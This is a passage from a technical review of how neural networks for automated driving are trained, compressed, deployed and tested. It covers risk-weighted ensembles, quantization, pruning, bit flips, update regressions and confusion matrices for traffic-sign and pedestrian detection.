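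On 200 test images, the average recall for a person (the share of the person's pixels that the network found) rose from 48.1% to 73.1%, while precision (the share of pixels labeled "person" that were correct) fell from 61.1% to 37.4%. For information signs, recall rose from 33.6% to 57.0% and precision fell from 67.6% to 36.9%. The network completely missed 61% fewer people and 38% fewer signs.

Some of the false pixels are harmless. The two rules disagreed mostly along the outlines of objects, where the new rule made people look larger than they were. But the new rule also produced 857 separate "person" areas in images that contained 368 such areas, while the standard rule produced 289. Thicker outlines can't explain the surplus, so many of the areas must have been false people or fragments of real ones. An emergency braking function would need later frames or another sensor to filter them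 out.

### Risk-aware training on speed limit signs

*Risk-Aware Neural Network Ensembles* (Alpizar Santana, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the University of York, applied penalties for mistakes to sign recognition. It used seven speed limits and an "other" class from a set of German sign photographs. Part of the work also appeared in a paper with Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson.

Alpizar Santana first trained 30 ordinary networks to measure how often each pair of signs was confused. He then rated every confusion by its frequency, how often a car meets the sign and the harm a mistake could do. Eleven confusions exceeded the acceptable level. The worst was reading 60 km/h as 80 km/h, which happened with 2.6% of the 60 km/h signs. For each of the eleven, he trained 30 more networks with weights of 2, 5 or 10 in the loss function.

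Finally, a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly recombines its best candidates) selected up to two, five or ten networks for an ensemble and set the weight of each network's score for each class. In the table, F1 is an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that reflects both misses and false alarms. Residual risk is the total amount by which the confusions exceed the acceptable level.

| Classifier | F1 | Residual risk |
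|---|---|---|
| Single networks, ordinary loss (average) | 0.9825 | 10.0 |
| Single networks, weighted loss (average) | 0.9813 | 10.3 |
| Ensemble of up to 2 networks | 0.9935 | 2.7 |
| Ensemble of up to 5 networks | 0.9938 | 1.5 |
| Ensemble of up to 10 networks | 0.9947 | 1.1 |

Weighting the loss of a single network mostly exchanged one mistake for another and did not reduce the total risk. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, giving a weight of 10 to the mistake of labelling dogs as cats made that mistake rarer, but the network then recognised only about 47% of the cats. Likewise, networks trained not to read 60 signs as 80 missed more of the real 80 signs.

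The ensembles did much better. With ten networks, the share of 60 km/h signs read as 80 fell from 2.6% to about 0.9%, based on figures converted back from the thesis's risk scale. That is a difference of about ten images, since each class had roughly 600 test images. The ensembles' test images were also shifted and rotated copies of only 800 originals.

A bigger problem is that Alpizar Santana compared the ensembles only with single networks. Averaging several ordinary networks usually reduces errors by itself, and the rise in F1 suggests that this happened here. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the risk ratings. Ten networks also need about ten times the computation of one, which may be more than a car's chip can handle, but the ensemble of two achieved most of the reduction.

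Minimising total risk can increase the risk from individual confusions. On the everyday photographs, the ten-network ensemble cut residual risk from 18.0 to 7.7, but the risk score for labelling a dog as a deer rose from 3.7 to 4.1. A developer who considers a particular confusion unacceptable should set a separate limit for it.

Mirzarazi and colleagues say this line of work weights every training image by its risk and is resistant to noise. The thesis instead weights selected confusions, and its sign experiments changed the position and angle of the test images but did not add noise.

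### Learning rate, batch size and stopping time

In gradient descent, the basic training method, each step changes a weight w according to

new w = w − η × slope of the loss

where η is the learning rate. A simplified model shows how this leads to underfitting. Suppose each visual pattern has its own weight, which starts at 0 and should reach 1, and a pattern appears in a share q of the images. If the loss is the squared error, averaged over the images and halved, each step multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − ηq. After t steps the network has learned

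1 − (1 − ηq)^t

of the pattern. The table compares a common pattern with a rare one, such as a detail that appears on a single type of sign.

| Training | Common pattern (50% of images) | Rare pattern (0.5% of images) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.1, 500 steps | 100% | 22% |
| Rate 0.01, 500 steps | 92% | 2% |
| Rate 0.01, 5,000 steps | 100% | 22% |
| Weight decay of 0.01, trained to the end | 98% | 33% |

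In the first row, the average loss has fallen by more than 99%, but the network has learned less than a quarter of the rare pattern. A developer who watched only the average might well stop training at this point. Stopping early is a standard precaution against overfitting, but it is safer to watch the validation loss of each important class as well. If the learning rate is too high (above 4 for the common pattern), the gap grows with every step and training fails.

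In this model, the result depends almost entirely on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Training at a tenth of the rate gives the same fit after ten times as many steps but a poorer fit after the same number, so a low rate on its own causes underfitting. Mirzarazi and colleagues claim instead that a low rate increases the risk of overfitting because the network spends longer on the same data.

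Real networks might still overfit more at low learning rates, for a different reason. Each training step normally uses a small random batch of images, so the slope of the loss is a noisy estimate. Larger steps amplify the noise, which can keep the network from fitting individual images too closely. This effect depends on the network and the data.

Batch size affects both the noise in the gradient estimates and the number of training steps. The Volkswagen network trained on 19,800 images in batches of 16, which took about 1,240 steps per pass through the data. Batches of 256 would leave only 77 steps per pass, so the network could underfit unless the developer raised the learning rate or trained for longer. However, smaller batches are more likely to miss rare classes. If a sign appears in 1% of the images, 85% of batches of 16 contain no example of it, compared with 8% of batches of 256.

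Regularization discourages a network from fitting its training images so closely that it memorises them. One common form, weight decay, adds a penalty of ½λw² for each weight. In the simplified model, the weight then settles at q / (q + λ) instead of 1. With λ = 0.01 (last row of the table), the weight for the common pattern barely changes, but the weight for the rare one falls by two thirds. Too much regularization can therefore erase the details that distinguish rare signs.

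The optimizer determines how the slope of the loss is turned into a step. Momentum adds part of the previous step to each new one, so steps in a consistent direction grow and can become ten times as large at the usual setting of 0.9. Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent slopes, which gives patterns with small slopes a larger share of the learning. Changing the optimizer can therefore alter the errors on rare signs while barely changing the overall error rate.

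### Does gradient descent find the best network?

The same paper credits gradient descent with the ability to reach the global minimum, the lowest loss that any setting of the weights can achieve. This is true of a bowl-shaped loss with a suitable learning rate, but the loss of a deep network has a more complicated shape. A single weight is enough for a counterexample:

loss = (w² − 1)² + 0.2w + 0.3

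This curve has two valleys, one near w = −1.02 with a loss of 0.10 and one near w = 0.97 with a loss of 0.50. Starting from w = 2, gradient descent with small steps settles in the nearer valley, where the loss is five times the lowest possible.

The lowest possible training loss would not be a good target. If some of the training labels are wrong, as they are in KITTI, a network that reaches it reproduces those errors. Developers look for weights that do well on new images, and many different sets of weights can do so.

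Gradient descent runs during development, and the installed network normally has fixed weights. Slow training therefore uses more of the developer's time and electricity but does not delay braking, contrary to Mirzarazi and colleagues' further objection that slow gradient descent causes long delays in autonomous vehicles.

It is harder to establish how much these settings matter compared with other choices. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the training settings for each architecture in their comparison of sign recognisers, so their results don't show how much worse the recognisers would perform with poor settings. An unsuitable learning rate usually causes high validation errors, so the developer can correct it before release. Settings that harm only rare classes are more dangerous because they have little effect on the average error, and the developer can miss them.

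### Same recipe, different random seed

Two networks trained with the same settings can still differ. Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Networks that differ only in their seed can score alike on the test set but behave differently under stress, for instance on blurred or unusual images. D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2020 and called it underspecification.

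This happens because several solutions fit the training data equally well. One network may recognise a 120 km/h sign by its digits, while another also relies on the crash barrier behind it.

Even if a test set contains difficult cases, the overall error rate may not show which of two networks handles them better. Suppose 50 of 10,000 test images show signs at night in the rain, and one network misreads 5 of them while the other misreads 25. If they do equally well on the remaining images, their overall error rates differ by 0.2 percentage points. With an error rate of about 2%, the margin of error on 10,000 images is nearly 0.3 points either way, so the developer could easily dismiss the difference as chance.

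In the York thesis, the residual risk of single networks on the everyday photographs ranged from about 2.5 to 8 when only high risks were counted. The networks differed in both loss weights and starting weights, so the starting weights account for only part of the range.

All cars with the same software version have the same weights, so a weakness caused by an unlucky random seed affects the whole fleet. A developer can train several networks with different seeds and compare them in difficult conditions before choosing one. A retrained network may also lose some of the previous network's strengths, even if the training recipe is identical.

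### Augmentation and pretraining

Augmentation gives the network altered copies of its training images, such as blurred, noisy or darkened ones. The training loss then falls only if the network recognises the object despite the change.

As part of their study of image perturbations, *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) retrained a segmentation network on altered images and then tested it on a computer-generated street scene in different weather. The scores measure how well the predicted areas overlap with the real ones, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

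| Weather | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.663 | 0.718 |
| Sunset | 0.685 | 0.748 |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 |

The altered images also came from a street scene that was not in the original network's training data, which probably explains much of the 0.055-point gain in clear weather. If the new scene helped equally in bad weather, the alterations themselves added about 0.10 points in fog and 0.21 in rain. They included artificial fog but no rain, so their benefit seems to extend to at least one kind of weather they did not simulate. Even after retraining, the network did much worse in fog than the original network had done in clear weather.

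Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained a network that steers a simulated car and controls its speed. After retraining, the car left the road on 6 test roads in fog, down from 12, and on 3 in rain, down from 8. In clear weather, failures fell from 5 to 3, but the car's position in the lane fluctuated more than twice as much on the roads it completed. Some of those roads may have been harder ones that the original network failed to complete, so the loss of smoothness could be smaller than it looks.

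An alteration can also make the label wrong, as when mirroring turns a "keep right" sign into a "keep left" sign. If blur removes every difference between a 60 and an 80 speed limit sign, the network can only guess, and training on such images makes it less certain about sharp ones that look similar. A developer therefore has to limit each alteration according to the class and size of the sign, because blur that leaves a large sign legible can make a small one unreadable.

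Pretraining changes the network's starting point, not the images. If pretraining has already brought the rare pattern's weight to 0.8 in the simplified model, the weight reaches 0.84 after 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, compared with 0.22 without pretraining. This fits Zhao and colleagues' sign recognition results, in which the best pretraining more than halved a transformer's errors on rare signs. But if the network learned something unhelpful in pretraining, rare signs provide the fewest examples to correct it. That may be one reason some kinds of pretraining did worse than others in the same tests.

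### Adversarial training

Ordinary augmentation alters images at random or by a fixed rule. Adversarial training searches for the small change that harms the network most, and then trains the network to give the right answer anyway. For an image x and a change δ of at most ε grey levels per pixel, it minimises the average of

max over δ of loss(x + δ)

Abrecht and colleagues list adversarial training, along with combining several sensors, among the possible defences against adversarial patches. But a patch changes a small area drastically, so training a network against faint changes across the whole image does not necessarily protect it from patches. Adversarial training also needs more computation, about eight times as much as ordinary training if the search for each perturbation takes seven steps.

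Adversarial training is difficult for sign recognition because faint differences can change a sign's meaning. Suppose that at a distance the gap in a 6 is only three grey levels brighter than the corresponding stroke of an 8. If adversarial training allows changes of up to two levels per pixel, its search can make the two digits identical. Training on these altered images teaches the network to ignore the difference, so it may also confuse the digits in unaltered images until the car is closer.

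Adversarial training should therefore help in some conditions and hurt in others. Sensor noise is less likely to cause errors in a network that ignores faint differences, but fog makes strong differences faint. If fog leaves 20% of the contrast, a difference of 15 grey levels shrinks to three, and the adversarially trained network may not respond to it. A developer who adopts the method to cope with noise should check the results in fog and on distant signs separately, because average accuracy over all conditions could rise while accuracy in both of these cases falls.

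## What can go wrong when the trained network is moved into the car?

A network is usually trained on a powerful computer with graphics cards and then runs on the car's control unit, a much smaller computer with a different chip and different software. Even if the weights stay the same, the pixels the network receives and the arithmetic it performs can change.

### What differs between the two computers

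| Step | Training computer | Car, typically |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A software library unpacks stored JPEG files | A hardware unit decodes the image, or the camera sends it uncompressed |
| Resizing | A library function | The chip's own scaler |
| Colour | Red, green and blue values | Brightness plus coarser colour, converted to red, green and blue |
| Number format | 32-bit floating point | 16-bit floating point or 8-bit integers |
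| Network layers | A general-purpose library | The chip maker's library or a compiled program |

Decoding a JPEG image means adding up the wave patterns in each block. Some decoders use a fast approximation of this sum, so two decoders can produce slightly different pixels from the same file. The gain in speed is a good reason to accept these differences. In *Accelerating Data Preprocessing for Efficient Vision Model Inference on Jetson Edge Device*, Chen, Alnaasan and colleagues (2026) achieved a speedup of up to 30% on large images by using the decoding unit of a small Nvidia computer.

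Resizing can alter the image if the car's software uses a different method from the training software. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the values 0, 0, 255 and 0, where 255 is a thin bright stroke, and the software halves the row. Averaging each pair gives 0 and 127.5, which turns the stroke grey. Keeping every second pixel gives either 0 and 255 or 0 and 0, depending on the starting pixel. A network trained on the averaged images may therefore receive strokes that are too bright or missing.

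The software can also distort shapes. If it squeezes a 1,920 × 1,080 image into a square, a round sign becomes an oval about half as wide as it is tall. Letterboxing avoids this by keeping the proportions and filling the rest of the square with a plain border. The choice can greatly affect accuracy, as a medical example shows. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested networks that measure a fetus's head on ultrasound images. With the same images and weights, the average error was 49 mm when the software squeezed the images and 17 mm when it letterboxed them.

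Many video chips use a colour format called NV12, which stores brightness for every pixel but only one pair of colour values for each block of 2 × 2 pixels. A sign 10 pixels wide has about 25 colour measurements instead of 100. The image also loses 14% of its contrast if the video stores black as 16 and white as 235, as video formats often do, but the software is set for 0 and 255.

Some mismatches arise inside the network. A pooling layer in ResNet networks takes an input 112 pixels wide, adds one pixel on each side and moves a three-pixel window in steps of two. The number of window positions is

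(112 + 2 − 3) / 2 + 1 = 56.5

When the calculated height and width of a layer's output fall between 56 and 57, some software rounds them down to 56. Other software rounds them up to 57, which adds a row and a column that the network never had in training. Detectors have a similar problem with the boxes they output. A box from column 10 to column 19 is 9 or 10 pixels wide, depending on whether the software counts both ends.

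### What the mismatches cost

*SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark from the Chinese company SenseTime, Beihang University and Yale University, measured these effects. The researchers trained each network with one fixed setup and then changed individual steps, using four decoders and 11 resizing methods. They tested more than 20 classifiers on ImageNet, five detectors on everyday photographs from the COCO collection and three segmentation networks on Cityscapes street scenes. (For language models they varied only the number format, which changed accuracy by less than half a point.)

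The table shows how many points three networks built on ResNet50 lost. The points measure accuracy for the classifier, mAP for the detector and overlap with the correct areas for the segmentation network.

| Mismatch | Classifier, originally 76.4 | Detector, originally 37.4 | Segmentation, originally 78.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.98 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| Resizing, average (worst) | 0.75 (1.69) | 1.12 (3.15) | 0.02 (0.04) |
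| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 8-bit numbers | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Rounding in the pooling layer | 1.24 | 3.14 | 4.02 |
| Enlarging images inside the network | not tested | 1.66 | 3.06 |
| Box calculation | not tested | 2.39 | not tested |
| All together | 3.95 | 10.67 | 4.51 |

Some of the largest losses in accuracy come from settings that a developer can correct once someone notices them, such as the rounding in the pooling layer. The combined loss made ResNet50 less accurate than the smaller ResNet34. EfficientNet-B4 lost 2.3 points, more than its 1.4-point lead over the next smaller model.

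Small networks lost the most accuracy. MobileNetV2 lost about 5 points, and a tiny network for microcontrollers lost 10, nearly all of it from the worst resizing method. Colour conversion reduced accuracy by at most 0.26 points in the convolutional networks but by about 1 point in some transformers. Sign recognisers might be more sensitive to colour than these classifiers, because a red ring can carry part of a sign's meaning.

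*SysNoise* also reports that mismatches can amplify each other. Converting ResNet50 to 8 bits lowered its score by 0.06 points on its own, but by a further 1.09 points when other mismatches were already present. For the detector, however, the combined loss is almost exactly the sum of the worst separate losses (10.6 points), and for the segmentation network it is well below the sum. Adding up the separate losses therefore gives only a rough indication of the combined loss, which has to be measured by testing the complete system.

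These percentages do not apply directly to traffic signs, which are easier to classify than the images in ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But if the mismatches lowered a sign recogniser's accuracy by only half a percentage point, a car that passes 60,000 signs a year would misread 300 more of them.

Such differences also occur outside the laboratory, for example on phones. According to *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026), Cidon and colleagues found that different mobile devices assigned different classes to 14% to 17% of the images in their experiments, largely because of compression formats and image signal processing.

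### Training for more than one setup

The usual remedies for bad images did not reliably help. None of the augmentation methods tested in *SysNoise* reduced the losses from all five mismatches studied, and adversarial training increased most of these losses. When networks adapted their settings to incoming images during use, ResNet50's loss from a changed decoder rose from 1 point to nearly 5.

Choosing the decoder or resizing method at random for the training images worked better. The table shows ResNet50's accuracy with three resizing methods from two image libraries, Pillow and OpenCV. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest pixel.

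| Resizing in training | Tested with Pillow, bilinear | Tested with OpenCV, bilinear | Tested with Pillow, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, bilinear | 76.6% | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| Pillow, nearest neighbour | 74.9% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Random mixture | 76.2% | 76.4% | 75.9% |

Two functions called "bilinear" gave results more than a point apart, so matching the method by name is not enough. The network trained on smooth images did badly on rough ones, while the network trained on rough images lost much less on smooth ones. Mixed training lowered the result by 0.4 points under the best-matched conditions, but made results nearly independent of the method.

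If the developer knows which chip the car will use, a simpler option is to resize the training images exactly as the chip will. Running the same few thousand images through both computers and comparing the pixels just before they enter the network would reveal most of the remaining input mismatches.

### Sign recognition on a small computer

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested sign recognition on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, using video from Indian roads. Existing recognisers scored 20 to 30 mAP points lower on continuous video than on still images. This gap may be due to the video rather than the chip, because the video contains blurred, half-hidden and distant signs that a collection of selected images may lack.

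One system detects road signs, tracks each one from frame to frame and classifies it with ResNet50. Combining up to five classifications of the same sign raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points compared with classifying each frame separately. At least 10.6 points of the single-frame error rate must therefore have come from mistakes that affected only some of a sign's frames.

Classifying each sign takes about 20 milliseconds, so the system slows down when there are more signs to classify. It processed only 13 frames a second when it ran the detector on every frame. Skipping the detector on some frames let it process 16 frames a second on a 55-minute drive without overheating. A speed test on single images would not have shown that speed depends on traffic and surroundings.

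### Rounding to 8 bits

Quantization saves memory and can speed up computation by storing numbers with fewer bits. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so the software divides the range of a layer's values into 255 equal steps:

stored integer = round(value / step), where step = range / 255

If the values lie between −6 and 6, the range is 12 and each step is 0.047. Raw scores of 2.30 and 2.20 for two classes then round to 49 and 47 steps, so the first is still higher. If one outlier stretches the range to 120, each step is 0.47. Both scores then round to 5 steps, and the software may return whichever class comes first in its list.

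Developers can cut off the outlier, give each filter its own range or keep sensitive layers at 16 bits. Finding a suitable range is easy for the weights, which are fixed, but the values passed between layers depend on the image. Developers therefore run sample images through the network and record these values, which is called range calibration (unrelated to the calibration of scores). If all the samples show daylight, headlights at night may produce values above the recorded maximum, which the software then reduces to that maximum.

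In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) converted five sizes of the detector YOLO12 without retraining them. The table shows mAP and processing time per image for three of the sizes.

| YOLO12 size | 32 bits | 16 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40.5 (3.8 ms) | 40.4 (2.2 ms) | 33.3 (2.6 ms) |
| Medium | 52.3 (20.5 ms) | 52.2 (6.3 ms) | 48.5 (6.9 ms) |
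| Extra-large | 55.1 (61.3 ms) | 55.1 (18.2 ms) | 52.0 (18.4 ms) |

According to the paper, 8-bit conversion gives the greatest gain in speed, but in its measurements the 16-bit networks were slightly faster at every size and lost almost no accuracy. These times come from a desktop graphics card. The 8-bit version may be faster on a car chip built for 8-bit arithmetic, so it is worth measuring both formats on the actual chip before accepting the 8-bit version's loss of several points of accuracy.

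The detectors in *SysNoise* lost at most 0.1 points at 8 bits, while YOLO12 lost 2.7 to 7.2 points on the same photo collection. The loss evidently depends heavily on the network and the conversion tool, so bit width alone is a poor predictor of it.

### Compressed networks in bad conditions

A compressed network can perform well on clean images but worse on poor-quality ones. In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) retrained four networks at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits with three quantization methods. Of the 48 combinations, 12 failed to learn properly, mostly at 2 bits. The table shows results for ResNet18 with one of the methods, LSQ. The last column gives the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the predicted class changed, measured on short sequences with gradually changing noise, blur, weather or position.

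| Bits | Clean images | 15 image corruptions, average | Nearest-neighbour resizing | Class changes between frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 71.1% | 32.8% | 69.2% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 31.7% | 66.1% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 70.5% | 31.0% | 64.8% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 26.4% | 59.5% | 24.5% |

At 8 bits, the network did slightly better than the original on clean images and about one point worse on corrupted ones. At 4 bits, it lost only 0.6 points on clean images, but its predictions changed almost one and a half times as often.

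The researchers also conclude that quantized networks are much more sensitive to resizing, but the evidence is weaker. If rounding were the cause, the 8-bit network should behave almost like the original, yet most of the loss already appears at 8 bits. The retraining may instead have made the networks more dependent on one resizing method.

Other tests give mixed evidence on whether 8-bit networks handle degraded images worse than the originals. Karimov and colleagues found that noise hurt the 8-bit detectors more, relative to their scores on clean images, but blur showed no consistent difference. Adding degraded images to the range calibration clearly helped only the largest model. *CrowdCC* (2026) compared 26 networks that count people in crowds. On one set of photographs, haze raised the counting error by 39% at 32 bits and 37% at 8 bits, while noise raised it by 49% at 32 bits and 51%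 at 8 bits.

Converting the network to fewer bits is riskier. *Recti-Q* (2026) found that 4-bit conversion looked successful on standard tests but lowered a small transformer's accuracy by more than 4 points when it had to recognise objects in sketches. The results suggest that 8-bit conversion causes modest extra losses in bad conditions, provided that it works well on clean images. None of these tests used traffic signs in real rain or darkness.

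### Pruning and rare signs

Pruning shrinks a network by removing weights, usually those closest to zero. Engineers often then train the remaining weights a little longer. In the simplified model of training described earlier, the weight for a common pattern reached 1 while the weight for a rare one reached 0.22. Removing every weight below 0.3 would delete the rare pattern and keep the common one. Real networks spread a pattern over many weights, so the damage is less clear-cut.

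Hooker and colleagues reported in 2019 that pruned image classifiers kept their overall accuracy, but most of the loss in accuracy fell on a small set of classes and unusual examples, according to *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026). Other researchers have since found the same imbalance in many models, and one group proved that pruning affects classes unequally even when all classes are equally common in the data.

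Some of the damage is avoidable. *Input-Layer Starvation* examined small networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, and traced most of the harm to a method that prunes each layer separately, including the small input layer. Standard software for image networks already leaves the first layer intact, so changing the pruning method would probably help less in a car.

Pruning can make a network much worse at recognizing a rare sign while barely changing its overall error rate. For example, if a rare sign makes up 0.5% of the 60,000 signs a car passes in a year, and pruning raises the error rate on that sign from 10% to 50%, the network makes 120 more mistakes, but its overall error rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. *Compressing Multi-Task Model for Autonomous Driving via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) applies pruning to a driving network and evaluates it on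 BDD100K road images with mAP, recall and average overlap. These metrics do not separate ordinary scenes from unusual ones, so a developer would also have to compare the original and pruned networks by class, weather and light.

### When a bit flips in the chip

A correctly converted network can still give a wrong answer if one of its numbers changes in the hardware's memory. Radiation can flip a bit, and an attacker can cause flips deliberately. In the usual 8-bit format, 5 is written as 00000101. Flipping the last bit changes it to 4, but flipping the first changes it to −123. In 32-bit floating point, a single flip can turn 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10³⁷.

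An attacker who knows which bits matter can sharply reduce a network's accuracy by flipping a few of them. *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites an attack that reduced a quantized ResNet18's accuracy from 68.9% to 0.1% by flipping 13 bits. Random flips are less harmful, but the paper also cites a case study in which they caused failures on a neural network chip at a rate far above the ISO 26262 limit of 10 per billion hours.

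That limit is very strict compared with ordinary misclassification rates. At that limit, a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would have three such failures a year in total. A recogniser that misreads 1% of signs makes 600 mistakes a year in every car. Even a chip a thousand times worse than the limit would add only one mistake a year for every 333 cars.

DeepDyve guards against bit flips with a small checker network that classifies every image alongside the main one. If the two agree, the system accepts the label. If they disagree, the main network runs again and the system accepts its second answer, whatever the checker's answer was. Relative to the main network, the extra computation is

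checker's computation + share of images on which they disagree

The networks agreed on 98.75% of photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign, and the extra computation was about 2.68% (1.43% + 1.25%). Merging the signs into 23 groups for the checker reduced the extra computation to 1.94%, but the checker then misses any bit flip that confuses two signs in the same group. The system caught roughly 95% to 98% of the misclassifications caused by random bit flips. A simpler check, which looks for unusually large values inside the network, caught about 3% at most, because an 8-bit number usually stays within the normal range after a bit flip.

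Rerunning the network helps only if the fault has gone by then. A flipped weight that stays in memory would produce the same wrong label until the system reloads the weights. DeepDyve also does not correct ordinary mistakes, since a network that misclassifies a clean 60 sign as an 80 sign will do so again. One image in 80 takes more than twice as long to process, and these are probably the difficult images, on which the networks are most likely to disagree.

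### Updates that break working cases

Mirzarazi and colleagues consider updates after deployment crucial for coping with unfamiliar driving scenarios, and they suggest refining networks continuously over the air. But an update can lower the overall error rate and still misread signs that the old version read correctly. Suppose the old version misreads 200 of 10,000 test signs and the new one misreads 150. The new version may have corrected 110 mistakes and introduced 60. At these rates, a car that reads 60,000 signs a year would make 300 fewer mistakes in total, but 360 of its remaining mistakes would be on signs that the old version would have read correctly.

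Mistakes that first appear after retraining can be more dangerous than old ones, because the driver may have learned to rely on the car where it used to be right. Their causes include a different random seed, a different balance of classes and the limited capacity of a small network. A developer can find them by comparing the old and new versions image by image and checking every label that has changed from right to wrong.

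To reduce the number of signs that an update newly misclassifies, engineers can start training from the old weights and add a penalty to the loss whenever the new network gets wrong an example that the old one got right. Too strong a penalty makes it harder for the network to learn anything new. Engineers also have to compare the old and new networks in their converted form, running on the car's chip. If a carmaker's fleet contains three generations of chip, one update becomes three programs, and each may introduce errors on different signs. A new version of the conversion software can also change the network's labels, even if the weights stay the same.

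### Software libraries and ISO 26262

ISO 26262 calls for developers to follow a coding guideline, check the code with analysis tools and avoid dynamic memory allocation, in which a program requests memory while it runs. Such a request can fail or take an unpredictable amount of time. The widely used machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch allocate memory dynamically and are built for far more uses than driver assistance. They also change often, so evidence about one version may not hold for the next.

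Mirzarazi and colleagues list a tool qualification report for the libraries as a remedy. This suits a library used only for training. Under ISO 26262, developers assess whether a fault in such a tool could introduce an error into the product, and how likely they are to detect it. Tests of the finished network would expose a fault that ruins accuracy, but perhaps not one that affects only a rare sign. A library that runs in the car is part of the product, and the standard sets separate requirements for it.

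Suppliers can avoid installing the training library in the car. They export the network to a file, and a compiler turns it into a program that uses a fixed amount of memory and contains only the operations the network needs. A small supporting library, developed under ISO 26262, then runs this program on the chip. The coding rules apply to a manageable amount of software, but following them does little to show that the network labels signs correctly. The same few loops process all 25.6 million of ResNet50's weights, so the code can meet every limit on complexity even when the network misclassifies signs.

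The compiler can also introduce errors. *SysNoise* notes that many chip makers supply operations whose inner workings developers cannot inspect, and that these often fail to reproduce the original results. Suppliers therefore have to compare the converted network with the original on the same images. Exact agreement is unrealistic after a change of number format, so they need a tolerance. A limit on the share of labels that change in each class is more useful than a limit on the average difference in raw outputs, because a tiny difference can change the label when two classes are nearly tied.

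## How can a developer show before release that mistakes are rare enough?

If the converted network gives the same labels as the original, the conversion has worked, but both networks may misclassify the same signs. Before release, a developer also needs to test the network on signs that were not used in training and show which ones it misclassifies, as well as how many.

### What a confusion matrix reveals

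A confusion matrix sorts test results by the true class and the label the network assigned. Here is an invented one for 10,000 signs.

| True sign | Read as 60 | Read as 80 | Read as stop | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4,950 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 80 | 20 | 4,870 | 0 | 10 | 4,900 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The network labels 9,900 signs correctly, so its accuracy is 99%. Yet it misses one stop sign in five, which barely lowers its accuracy because only 1% of the signs are stop signs. The matrix also shows that the network labels 0.8% of the 60 signs as 80 but only 0.4% of the 80 signs as 60. Overestimating the limit is usually the more dangerous mistake.

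Suppose a new version halves the mistakes on speed limits, from 80 to 40, but misses 50 stop signs instead of 20. Its accuracy rises to 99.1%, although it now finds only half the stop signs. Recall averaged over the three classes falls from 92.8% to 83.1%, which would alert the developer. Another option is to multiply each count by a cost. With costs of 100 for a missed stop sign, 10 for reading 60 as 80, 2 for reading 80 as 60 and 1 for a missed speed limit, the totals are

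old version: 20 × 100 + 40 × 10 + 20 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 2,460

new version: 50 × 100 + 20 × 10 + 10 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 5,230

The more accurate version does more than twice as much expected harm.

Mirzarazi and colleagues recommend the confusion matrix and write that the result must exceed "a certain level", but they don't specify the level. A single level would not be enough, because an error rate that is tolerable for reading a speed limit of 80 as 60 may be far too high for missing a stop sign. Recall estimates for rare classes are also uncertain. With only 100 stop signs in the test, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere between 71% and 87%.

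### Weighting mistakes by distance

Weighting mistakes by class still treats all pedestrians alike, however far away they are. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues propose scoring pedestrian detection separately by distance. They cite braking distances of 10 metres from 30 km/h and 29 metres from 50 km/h, and suggest testing on pedestrians 10 to 20 metres away and 30 to 50 metres away. They give priority to pedestrians ahead of the car in towns.

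Separate scores can reverse a ranking, as an invented test with 1,000 pedestrians shows.

| Distance | Pedestrians | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 m | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| 30 to 50 m | 300 | 15 | 45 |
| Further away | 600 | 180 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 120 |

Detector B misses fewer pedestrians overall than detector A, but it misses three times as many within 50 metres. A developer choosing a detector for emergency braking in towns would probably prefer A.

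Within each distance band, Si and colleagues use weights to combine recall, precision and the accuracy of the box around the pedestrian. They also suggest plotting the measures separately and defining a minimum acceptable surface, so that a detector cannot make up for dangerously low recall with excellent precision. They do not propose values for the weights or the minimum surface, and they do not test any detectors.

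Distance is only a rough guide to danger, because a pedestrian walking away from the road is at less risk than one equally close who is about to step onto it. A developer can refine the score using the time left before a collision, and should report results separately for children, cyclists and wheelchair users.

### Which confusions need the most evidence?

A recogniser with 43 classes can mistake one class for another in 43 × 42 = 1,806 ways, too many to examine equally closely. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, in *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving* (2021), rank these confusions by how similar the two classes look to the trained network.

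They run the training images through the network and record the raw numbers it produces before softmax. For each class, they describe these numbers by a bell-shaped distribution and then calculate how far apart each pair of distributions lies. If there were only one raw number and both classes had the same spread s, this measure (the Bhattacharyya distance) would be

d = (difference between the means)² / (8s²)

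The vulnerability of a pair of classes a and b is

v(a, b) = 1 − d(a, b) / largest distance between any two classes

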